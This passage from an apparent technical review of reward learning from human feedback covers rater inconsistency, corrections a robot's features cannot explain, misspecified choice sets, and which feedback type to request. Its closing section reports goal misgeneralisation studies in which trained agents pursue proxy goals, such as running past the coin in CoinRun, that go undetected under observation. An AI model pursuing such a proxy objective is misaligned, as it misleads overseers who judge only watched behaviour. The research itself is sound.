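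In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the errors don't simply cancel out. Some of the 13-point difference may be an artefact, though, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

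Slight preferences seem to be especially unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons of language-model answers after three days. Their "slightly better" judgements were inconsistent enough that the paper tested its models only on the "much better" ones. This makes the data more reliable but removes the close calls, which are often the comparisons that could distinguish a nearly right objective from the intended one.

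Ghafouri and colleagues don't think inattention explains all the inconsistencies, because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. They think people often form a judgement only when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. When that happens, the rater may have no settled intended objective for the model to learn. They suggest repeating a small share of the items to find out where this occurs. Repetition would not reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, since each may answer consistently.

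## Corrections that the agent's model cannot explain

The methods so far explain feedback by adjusting the weights of features the agent already has. Suppose the owner pushes the cup sideways because it is passing too close to their body, and the agent has features only for height, the laptop and length. No combination of weights expresses what the owner wants, but some will fit the push slightly better than others, and the agent will change its objective accordingly.

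An agent's model is misspecified when it cannot represent the intended objective or the way the human gives feedback. Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this problem, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between objectives that the model contains. To notice that all of them are wrong, the agent has to check how well its best explanation fits the corrections.

### Measuring how well a push fits

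Bobu and colleagues use a quantity they call situational confidence to detect corrections that the robot's model can't explain. This is the parameter β from the Boltzmann model, which the robot estimates from each piece of feedback instead of keeping fixed. If a push looks erratic under every set of weights, the estimate is low, and the robot takes this as a sign that its features can't explain the push.

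To estimate β without knowing the weights, they assume that the person first decides what the features should be after the push, and then chooses a push that achieves this. The robot measures how much the push changed its features and searches for the smallest push that would have changed them equally. Both pushes lead to the same feature values and therefore the same reward, so they differ only in effort. An approximation then gives

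P(push) ∝ β^(k/2) · exp(−β · λ · (actual squared effort − minimal squared effort))

where k is the number of dimensions of a push and λ says how much effort counts. The value of β that makes the observed push most probable is

confidence = k / (2λ · (actual squared effort − minimal squared effort))

Suppose the arm's only feature is height, k = 3 and λ = 1. An owner who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down, with a squared effort of 5. A push straight down would have lowered the cup just as much with a squared effort of 4.5, so the confidence is 3 / (2 × 0.5) = 3. An owner who wants the cup away from their body pushes two units sideways and one unit down. The squared effort is again 5, but a push one unit straight down would have changed the height by the same amount with a squared effort of 1, so the confidence is 3 / (2 × 4) = 0.375.

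These numbers depend on λ, so the robot needs examples to compare them with. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a robot arm once during a motion, to change the cup's angle or its distance from the table or the person. The arm did not learn from the pushes. The researchers then calculated what the confidence would have been if the robot's model had included different subsets of features. Confidence was significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the features in the model, so the robot would have learned something false from them under the ordinary update.

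With these examples, the robot can estimate the probability q that its features explain a new push, and it shrinks the update accordingly:

θ(new) = θ(old) − α · q · (Φ(after the push) − Φ(before the push))

Suppose both pushes lower the height feature by 0.3 and α = 2. The height weight rises by 0.54 if q is 0.9 for the downward push, but by only 0.12 if q is 0.2 for the sideways push. A robot could also respond to low confidence by ignoring the push completely or stopping to ask what the person meant.

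### Confidence in demonstrations

For a demonstration, the robot calculates how well each combination of weights and β explains the whole motion. It has no push to measure, because a demonstration doesn't start from a plan made by the robot. Bobu and colleagues used 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided an arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

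| Instruction | Feature known to the robot? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right objective, with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that people were avoiding the laptop |
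| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 together |

The first two results are what the method should produce. In the third test, some people's paths around their own body also kept the cup away from the laptop, so the robot had an explanation that fit well but was false. Other people moved the cup directly past the laptop, and the robot had little confidence in any explanation of those demonstrations. Combining all 12 left it with low confidence, though it still favored the laptop explanation.

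The fourth test shows that a robot can have the right feature and still misinterpret people's motions. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole motion, so the best trajectory lowered the cup to the table immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, which the robot interpreted as poor performance.

### Less unintended learning

Bobu and colleagues then tested the shrunken update with 12 other people, 10 of whom had a technical background. The arm either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and it either had or lacked the feature that participants needed to correct. The researchers first showed participants the desired motion. Each participant then corrected one robot that estimated its confidence and another that gave every push equal weight.

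| | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.999) | Lower with estimated confidence (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.158) | Lower with estimated confidence (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the first robot (p = 0.0046). They did not think it understood them better (p = 0.46) or completed the task better (p = 0.348). This is unsurprising, since a robot without the right feature can avoid learning something false but can't learn what the person wants.

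### Models that can explain anything

According to Bobu and colleagues, the biggest limitation may be that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if its model is rich. Suppose the arm in the sideways-push example also had a feature for sideways distance from the laptop. The smallest push that reproduced both feature changes would then be the owner's push, so the difference in effort would be zero and the confidence unlimited. The robot would conclude that the owner was protecting the laptop, although they were protecting themselves.

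A neural network that can represent almost any reward function can nearly always fit one to a single push. Only varied feedback can reveal that the model is missing a feature, because each push may fit some objective even when no single objective fits them all. Adding features makes it less likely that the right one is missing, but harder to notice when it is.

Low confidence is also ambiguous because, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. A clumsy owner who wants the cup lower may accidentally push sideways, and the robot would calculate the same 0.375. The *Q-OIL* data showed that corrections can be very clumsy.

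### Teaching the missing feature

Merker and colleagues had a robot name a feature it was unsure about, but that feature was already on the robot's list. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets people add new features. When the robot's confidence in a correction falls below a threshold, it asks for feature traces, which are short movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, a person puts the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in several directions and from different heights.

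A small neural network then learns to give each state a feature value between 0 and 1. The robot assumes that the value falls along each trace, and models each pair of states as a Boltzmann choice:

P(s has the higher value) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

It also assumes that all traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value. One movement can therefore provide a lot of data. Ten traces of 39 states each, the average length in the experiments, give 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 ties.

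The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then applies the ordinary update to the correction it could not explain. The update now works and changes the new feature's weight. The robot learns what the feature is from the traces, and the original push is evidence of how much the feature matters.

The researchers compared learning the missing feature from traces with training a neural network on demonstrations to learn the reward function. The network also received the known features. In three tasks, the missing feature was distance from a laptop, a table or a person. With the same number of traces as demonstrations, the reward function learned from traces was closer to the true one (p < 0.0001) and led to better motions. Adding more demonstrations did not consistently improve the results of the demonstration method. One reason may be that good demonstrations avoid the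 laptop, whereas traces start right above it. Traces also let the agent learn what a feature is separately from how it trades off against the others.

The method required the researchers to know in advance whether the feature depended on positions or orientations. Networks that received both picked up accidental correlations, so the reported networks received only one or the other.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds also taught the three features in a simulator. Their features were much better than random and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096), although 12 people are too few to show that their features were as good as the expert's. The researchers told them which feature to teach, but someone who has just pushed a robot away may not be able to say what was bothering them. It is also not obvious where to begin a trace for a feature such as comfort.

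### Features that exist but are wrong

When a robot can't explain a correction, it sometimes needs to extend an existing feature rather than learn a new one. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) consider a robot that learned to avoid a laptop while a vase was standing on it. If someone moves the laptop, the robot can't tell whether the feature should move too or stay with the vase. It may then have low confidence in a correction near the laptop even though it already has a laptop feature. If the robot added a feature every time this happened, it would accumulate near-duplicates, which could create new accidental correlations. Lourenço and colleagues propose that the robot first use the corrections to check whether an existing feature relates to the object. If one does, the robot extends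 that feature to the new position with artificially generated data. Otherwise, it asks the person to teach a new one.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language to correct a robot's set of features when one is missing, irrelevant or too narrow. If someone tells the robot not to spill coffee on their laptop, a language model adds a feature for the laptop, broadens it to all electronics and removes an irrelevant feature for a bowl. The robot still learns the weights from demonstrations. In simulated navigation tasks that needed all three changes, the method scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best). An earlier method that only adds features, from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), scored 0.69. When the only problem was a missing feature, both scored 1.00.

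In a study, 12 people who typed their corrections felt that the newer method understood their intent better (p = 0.006). But the researchers had assigned them preferences that a language model could easily guess, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The paper acknowledges that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are the ones a robot most needs to learn from its owner. The method also ignores anything a sentence reveals about the weights, as when a person asks the robot to stay even further away.

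Language can also fail if the robot cannot make the change that a sentence describes. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) corrects robots by adding a bias to their actions, which can fix a grasp that misses by a few centimetres. But over 70% of the failing instructions lacked a target or a plan, and no such bias can direct a robot to "the other bowl".

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the person moves objects while the robot repeats the same motion. These scene edits are also feature traces. Ngui, McBeth and Amato record the person moving a laptop from a position where the robot's motion is unacceptable to one where it is fine, and the robot learns the feature from the laptop's movement.

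Edits can also express preferences that don't involve the robot's position. If someone wants a cup on the table kept away from the laptop, they can't show this by moving the arm, because that doesn't change the distance between the two objects. In the virtual-reality interface, people can also change an object's properties, for example by swapping an empty cup for a full one.

The researchers compared four models for learning a feature from such traces. One was the network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. A second, relational model instead takes the gripper's position relative to each object as input, so moving the laptop left is equivalent to moving the gripper right. The other two are graph models, which learn the relations between objects.

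In a scene with only a laptop, all four models learned the feature from movements of the arm. When a cup was beside the laptop, none of them did, because moving the arm away from one object also moved it away from the other. Edits moved only the laptop, and the relational model came close to learning the true feature from them. The graph models marked too wide an area as bad, and the original network did not connect the feature with the laptop.

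The edits therefore contained the necessary information, but only one model could use it. That model also has built-in information about which relations are likely to matter. In a third scene, where the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup, the graph models did better than this model at learning that a closed cup made the laptop irrelevant.

Because Ngui and colleagues generated the traces themselves, they knew which object mattered and moved only that one. Someone at home might move the cup and the laptop together, which would again leave it unclear which object mattered. The researchers plan a user study of when people correct the scene and when they correct the robot.

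### Options that the person did not have

An agent can have every feature it needs and still misread feedback because it is wrong about what else the person could have done. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright. The joystick is hard to control, and the best this person can do is spill 75% of the coffee. If the robot assumes they could have spilled none, it concludes they like spilling coffee.

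For example, suppose the robot considers two objectives equally likely, maximizing the fraction of coffee that stays in the cup or maximizing the fraction that spills. The person has β = 5, can spill either 75% or 100% of the coffee, and chooses 75%.

| Options the robot assumes, by amount spilled | Probability that the person wants the cup upright |
|---|---|
| 75% or 100% (correct) | 0.78 |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 0.08 |
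| 75% only | 0.50 |
| 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% | 0.02 |

If the robot assumes that the person had more options than they really did, it becomes fairly sure of the opposite of the truth, and two more such demonstrations would lower the probability it assigns to the truth below 0.001. It learns nothing if it assumes that the person had no alternative.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general version of this for people who always choose their best available option. A robot that overestimates which options a person has will be at least as certain of the person's objective as it should be, and in the worst case it becomes completely certain of a wrong one. If it underestimates them, it will be at most as certain as it should be, and in the worst case it keeps its original beliefs. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore recommend assuming too few options rather than too many.

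The robot can't wait for the person to demonstrate the whole choice set, because someone who is trying to teach well will rarely show the bad options. If a person with β = 5 can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, there is at most a 29% chance that they turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives that the person could probably have managed, by adding small random errors to the demonstration, using fewer joystick commands, or changing the commands less often. If most of these alternatives spill more coffee than the person did, the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

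Ten students tested this on three tasks that the researchers had made impossible to demonstrate well. In one, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The robot inferred the true objective more accurately than one that assumed people could demonstrate anything, and participants preferred it (p < 0.01). It also did better than a robot that considered only random errors. The method assumes people are doing the best they can, so it could infer the wrong objective from someone who deliberately tilts the cup a little. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots that copy actions. Its robot considers slightly different actions that the person may have meant to show. It learned to hit a puck every time from demonstrations that sometimes missed.

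In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) seem to give the opposite advice, which is to assume a large choice set. They simulated demonstrations in small gridworlds with lava and measured regret relative to a robot that knew the real options, so negative regret means that assuming the wrong choice set happened to help.

| Options the robot assumed | Could the person give the best demonstration in either set? | Average regret |
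|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The last row is the dangerous case, although the median regret was zero in every row and a few extreme cases account for most of this row's average. Here the robot assumes the person had better options that they lacked and overlooks worse ones that they had, so their choice can look like the worst available. The last row of the table for the coffee example has the same problem. Freedman and colleagues favour a large set of assumed options because it makes this combination of errors less likely.

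But these figures are compatible with the other recommendation. A robot that assumes only options the person really has is always in the first row, where the average regret is small. A robot that assumes too many may be in the second or fourth row, depending on whether the person can give the best demonstration, and it usually can't tell which. Assuming too few options therefore seems safer as long as the person really has them, so it makes sense to generate them from the person's own demonstration.

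*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that small errors in a model of human behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also identifies assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so improving the model is still worthwhile.

Both studies of choice sets used demonstrations, but corrections raise the same problem. Suppose the owner sits beside the arm and can reach it only from the side. To lower the cup, they have to push it two units sideways for every unit down. The robot compares this with a push straight down, which the owner could not have given, and again calculates a confidence of 0.375. It may then ask them to teach a new feature, although they care only about height. If the robot considered only pushes the owner could give, the smallest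 one that lowered the cup as far would be the one they gave, and the robot would learn from it as usual.

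## Experiments that compare the kinds of feedback

So far, people have mostly chosen whether to demonstrate, correct, stop or rate. An agent can also request the kind of feedback it expects to learn the most from. Most experiments on such requests use simulated teachers, which know the intended reward function and follow a fixed rule, and only a few involve real people.

### Choosing what to ask for

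Jeon and colleagues propose that the agent calculate the expected information gain of each available type of feedback and request the type with the highest gain. In the cup example, suppose the agent knows that the length weight is −1. The height weight is either −1 or +1 and the laptop weight is either −2 or 0, with all four combinations equally likely, so there are 2 bits to learn. With β = 0.5, a demonstration chosen from the four trajectories has an expected gain of 0.93 bits. The best comparison, between the high and low straight paths, has an expected gain of 0.47 bits because the answer depends only on the height weight. If the agent already knew the laptop weight, both types would have an expected gain of 0.47 bits, and it could ask for whichever is easier to give.

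The agent can also take the cost of feedback into account from the start. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) subtracts the cost of a question from its gain, while *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) divides the gain by the logarithm of the cost. The table applies both rules to the example, along with gain divided by cost. A demonstration costs 20 units and a comparison 10, as in *INQUIRE*, and the subtraction rule counts each unit of cost as 0.02 bits.

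| Rule | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gain alone | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Gain minus cost | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Gain divided by cost | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| Gain divided by the natural logarithm of cost | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Gain per unit of cost narrowly favours the comparison, while the other rules favour the demonstration. Dividing by the logarithm of cost removes most of the effect of differences in cost. In *INQUIRE*, a demonstration has four times the cost of a plus or minus, but the logarithm of its cost is only 1.9 times as large. The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of cost. If cost were measured in minutes, the gain from a one-minute comparison would be divided by zero.

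Subtracting cost from gain has the advantage of letting the agent know when to stop making requests. At 0.05 bits per unit, neither request in the example would be worth its cost. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, stopping when no request was worth its cost gave close to the best possible total of gain minus cost.

### Starting with a demonstration

Jeon and colleagues tested which type of feedback an agent would choose, using eight gridworlds of 25 by 25 coloured cells, four for training and four for testing. The reward depended on the cells' red, green and blue values. One agent could request only demonstrations, another only comparisons, and a third could request either. Each made ten requests, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 intended objectives. The simulated teacher never made a mistake, so every answer ruled out some objectives.

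Demonstrations ruled out many objectives at first but soon stopped helping. Comparisons ruled them out more slowly but eventually eliminated more. The agent with both options did best by requesting demonstrations early and comparisons later. It reached a smaller feasible set and lower regret than the agent with only demonstrations, and needed fewer requests than the agent with only comparisons. Once the remaining objectives have the same best trajectory, another demonstration can't separate them, but a comparison between two imperfect trajectories may.

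However, the selection rule slightly favoured demonstrations. Although the paper proposes information gain, this experiment used the number of objectives that would remain, taking the average for demonstrations but the worst case for comparisons. A comparison that splits 100 equally likely objectives into groups of 60 and 40 leaves 52 on average, but it was scored as leaving 60.

Bıyık and colleagues measured how many comparisons a demonstration can replace. A simulated teacher gave a robot one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. Without the demonstration, the robot needed 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 with a simulated Fetch arm to estimate the intended weights equally well. One demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons.

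More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one in the landing game, but in the driving task they helped only early on. With the arm, three were worse than one but better than none. The researchers attribute this to the lower quality of the arm demonstrations, which made the robot too confident in the wrong weights.

They also prove that demonstrations should come before questions that the robot chooses. A demonstration that doesn't depend on the robot's behaviour carries the same information whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing it. The argument is sound for a single question. For a series, the proof also assumes that the robot asks the best possible series of questions. The robot actually picks only the best next question each time, which they acknowledge carries no general guarantee. In simulations of four tasks, with 100 random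 objectives each, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

The theorem doesn't determine when people should give corrections. People can give both corrections and demonstrations without being asked, but a correction depends on what the robot was doing, so the information it provides varies from stage to stage.

In a user study, 15 participants taught a Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each participant trained one version of the robot with five keyboard demonstrations, and another with one demonstration and 15 answers to comparison questions. Participants more often said that the second version did the task better and that they would use it again (p < 0.05 for both).

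The researchers had chosen these amounts of feedback because simulated teachers did about equally well with both. The difference in the study therefore probably arose because real people found it hard to demonstrate, and many complained about the controls. The version that learned only from demonstrations often did not try to reach the goal. In several cases it had learned to avoid the block too strongly, and in one test the block was closer to the robot than it had been in training. Participants did not find the combination significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each comparison. No version learned from comparisons alone, so the study doesn't show how much the single demonstration contributed.

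### Where corrections fit in

The agent in *INQUIRE* can request demonstrations, corrections, comparisons or a plus-or-minus rating. Fitzgerald and colleagues tested it with a simulated teacher that always answered optimally. In three of the four tasks (controlling a simple dynamical system, landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza), the agent asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, though it occasionally asked for another demonstration in the landing task. The fourth task was to estimate eight weights directly, without access to demonstrations. The agent asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 of its 20 requests in that task, then for comparisons.

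This pattern makes sense because the teacher supplies the better option in a correction, which helps when the agent knows too little to propose a good one. In a comparison, the agent picks both options the teacher chooses between, which is an advantage once it knows what it is unsure about.

When the researchers assigned costs of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a plus or minus, the agent asked for a plus or minus more often at the start in the dynamical system, in the middle when estimating weights, and throughout the landing task. The order in which it requested the types of feedback therefore depended on both their costs and the task. *INQUIRE* also interprets a plus as the teacher choosing that trajectory over all the others, but the simulated teacher gave a plus to any trajectory above a threshold.

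On average, the *INQUIRE* agent learned more accurate weights than agents limited to one type of feedback and an agent that always began with three demonstrations. Its advantage was clearest when every request had to start from the same state. In that case, an optimal teacher gives nearly the same demonstration each time, so a second one adds little.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) compares different mixtures of feedback. The robot has no list of features and learns a reward function with neural networks. The networks learn to score a demonstration above slightly distorted copies of it, and a correction above the robot's original motion and distorted copies of the correction. When a person compares two trajectories, the networks learn to score the preferred one above the other.

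Fifteen simulated people taught a simulated arm to keep a cup close to a table or away from a laptop. They gave six pieces of feedback in every condition, split evenly between the available types.

| Feedback | Result |
|---|---|
| Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons | Lowest regret (p < 0.05) |
| Six corrections, or three corrections and three demonstrations | Next lowest |
| Six demonstrations, six comparisons, or three comparisons with three of either other type | Higher regret |

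Corrections did well here partly because of their timing. The simulated people gave all their demonstrations before the robot updated its reward function, but each correction responded to what the robot had learned so far. Mehta and Losey attribute the difference to this. Responding to what the robot has learned is a large part of what corrections are for, but a demonstrator who could watch the robot between demonstrations might have closed some of the gap. The default order was demonstrations, then corrections, then comparisons, and the researchers did not test any others.

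They also ran a study in which 15 people taught a physical robot arm, but it compared four learning algorithms rather than types of feedback. Their own algorithm received two pieces of each type, and the others received different mixtures, so its better results don't show which type helped. One observation is relevant to the order of feedback. With two of the other algorithms, people could switch to corrections after two demonstrations, but the robot was still so far from doing the task that they kept demonstrating all of it, since it is hard to correct a motion that is almost entirely wrong.

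The benefit of adding comparisons also depends on whether the robot has the right features. In another test, 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. With all three relevant features, Bıyık and colleagues' method did better than the neural networks. With one feature missing, it got worse with more answers, because it had to fit them using only the other two.

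### Combining more kinds of feedback

Corrections did less well when Metz and colleagues compared six types of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and road traffic. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which give a reward to a group of similar states and actions) and comparisons between descriptions. They trained each reward function on 10,000 pieces of feedback of one type. Nobody could push a robot that many times, so the experiment is better evidence about what the types contain than about how quickly a person could teach with them.

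No type of feedback was best in every environment. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally led to the best behaviour, while demonstrations did best in a swimming task. The success of descriptions may not carry over to real people, because the simulated people stated each group's true average reward.

The simulated demonstrations and corrections contained the same expert motions. The reward function was trained to rate a motion above random behaviour when it was used as a demonstration, and above what a less skilled agent had done from the same state when it was used as a correction. Reward functions learned from these two types of feedback matched the true one less closely than those learned from the other types. But a close match was a poor predictor of how well an agent trained on the reward function would behave, and some agents did almost as well as the experts with a reward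 function that matched poorly.

Corrections were the worst type of feedback in an early trial with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers also averaged pairs of reward functions learned from different types of feedback. Every pair without corrections led to better behaviour than either of its members alone, while corrections tended to make a combination worse. These poor results are partly due to how the researchers generated the corrections, which went straight to expert behaviour. They therefore rarely ranked two imperfect motions, which is where corrections can add something to demonstrations.

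In the main experiments, the average of all six reward functions did as well as the best single type for the running robot, but no better than a typical single type for a walking one. Weighting each reward function by its confidence did not reliably fix this. Baur and colleagues instead train one reward function on all types together, with a separate probability model for each type, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. On reinforcement learning benchmarks, they report that this recovers the reward better and produces more robust behaviour than using a single type. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, however, that sources may conflict, in which case the result depends on how the agent combines them.

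### When the assumed reliability is wrong

The *INQUIRE* agent assumed β = 20 for every type of feedback, and its simulated teacher never gave poor answers. Ghosal and colleagues show that the best type of feedback to request depends on how reliable people are. In their simulated gridworlds, demonstrations had the highest information gain when the teacher was reliable, but comparisons had a higher gain when the teacher was unreliable, even though β was the same for both types.

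This is surprising, since a demonstration is a choice from many more options, but many of those options may reveal nothing. Suppose there are four equally likely objectives and 24 possible trajectories. Under each objective, a different trajectory is worth 4 units more than the other 23, which are all equally good. That leaves 20 trajectories that aren't the best under any objective. The best comparison shows two of the other four.

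| β | Gain from a demonstration | Gain from the best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.23 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 1 | 1.20 bits | 0.44 bits |

At β = 0.25, the demonstrator picks one of the 20 uninformative trajectories 78% of the time. A comparison leaves these out, so even an unreliable answer is a choice between informative trajectories.

An agent that assumes the same β for every type of feedback may also request a less informative type. In the cup example, if the owner's demonstrations have a β of only 0.1, each provides 0.06 bits. An agent that assumes a β of 0.5 expects 0.93 bits from a demonstration, so it requests one instead of a comparison, which would provide 0.47 bits.

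Ghosal and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, in which β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, but the agent assumed it was 1 for all three. Knowing the true values mattered particularly for choosing what to request. In another case, where demonstrations were the most reliable type and the agent overestimated β for every type, the right values mattered more for interpreting the answers.

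The researchers estimated β by giving simulated teachers a known objective and observing how well they chose. With five pieces of feedback for each of four such objectives, the agent learned almost as well as if it had known β. The estimate also helped with simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments. It didn't help with demonstrators who were too optimistic or pessimistic, because no single β described their behaviour well.

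Seven real people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned objectives in a gridworld. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult with slippery controls. The comparisons were easy, and people answered them almost perfectly. Estimating β from a person's feedback on the other four objectives improved learning from demonstrations and did not worsen learning from comparisons. The benefit was especially large when the agent chose between the two types of feedback. The sample is very small, and outside a laboratory it may be hard to get people to act on an objective that isn't their own.

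### How far the order holds

The simulations mostly support starting with broad feedback, usually one or a few demonstrations, and then asking about specific differences. Larian and colleagues' feasible sets fit this order, since demonstrations narrowed the set most when feedback was scarce and comparisons narrowed it most when feedback was unlimited. It is less clear where corrections belong. They came before comparisons in the one *INQUIRE* task without demonstrations, and Mehta and Losey put them between demonstrations and comparisons, but no experiment tested that position against the alternatives.

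The order is also only a default. If the agent can ask from only one starting state, a second demonstration may add almost nothing. If giving a plus or minus takes little enough effort, it can be worth asking for one at any stage, including the first. If people demonstrate badly, it may be better to begin with comparisons.

None of these studies compared different orders of feedback with real people. In three of them, people gave both demonstrations and comparisons. Two of the three made demonstrating hard, one by having people control a robot arm with a keyboard and the other by giving them slippery controls. In the third, by Mehta and Losey, people guided the arm by hand, but the study did not compare types of feedback. People who can take hold of the arm may demonstrate much more reliably, which would make the case for starting with a demonstration stronger than the other two studies suggest.

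## Wrong objectives that draw no correction

People correct what an agent does, so they have no reason to correct a wrong objective that leads to acceptable behaviour wherever someone is watching. In the opening example, the agent with a laptop weight of −1 instead of −2 goes wrong only on the second table, where the detour adds seven decimetres. It could cross the first table any number of times without being pushed. If the owner makes no mistakes, their silence there is equally likely whether their own laptop weight is −1 or −2, so it doesn't help the agent tell the two apart.

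### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration of this problem is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million steps of training, the agents finished these levels competently. But when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

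They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The training reward was correct throughout, so it was equivalent to a supervisor who never made a mistake. Such a supervisor would not have corrected the agent's direction during training, because running to the right always led to the coin.

Counting how often an agent gets the coin can also hide a wrong objective. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. Someone who checked only for the coin would have seen the standard agent succeed in more than half the levels.

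The agent's wrong goal could be to move right or to reach the end wall, and ordinary levels don't show which. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. However, the part of the agent that predicts future reward predicted the most just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The part that chooses actions and the part that predicts reward had learned different wrong goals, both of which led to the coin in training.

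Other agents in the study learned other substitutes. One was rewarded for opening chests in levels where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Another learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training could not have settled which choice was right, because the reward would have been the same whether its designer wanted lines or yellow things.

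Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity of demonstrations. The difference between the right and wrong goals changes what the agent should do only in situations it has not yet met, whereas rescaling the weights does not change it at all.

### Adding the missing situations

More varied training helps. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere. But no fixed amount of variety is always enough. Langosco and colleagues also used a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, and found that the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

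Training can also search for the revealing levels rather than wait for them. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) favours levels where the agent's regret is high, which are often the ones where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. In a similar cheese task, it worked when 1% of the available levels were of this kind. But the method needs a reward function to estimate regret, and an agent that learns from corrections doesn't have a reliable one.

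Ideally, the agent would notice an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert agent when it was unsure what to do. This improved its results, but it rarely asked for help when it came across the misplaced coin. It mostly asked at the far wall, after it had run past the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

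The researchers then trained two helper programs on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The one that was given the screen image called in the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that was given only the agent's internal representation called in the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent did not represent the coin at all, in which case it could not have been uncertain about it.

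### What one environment can never reveal

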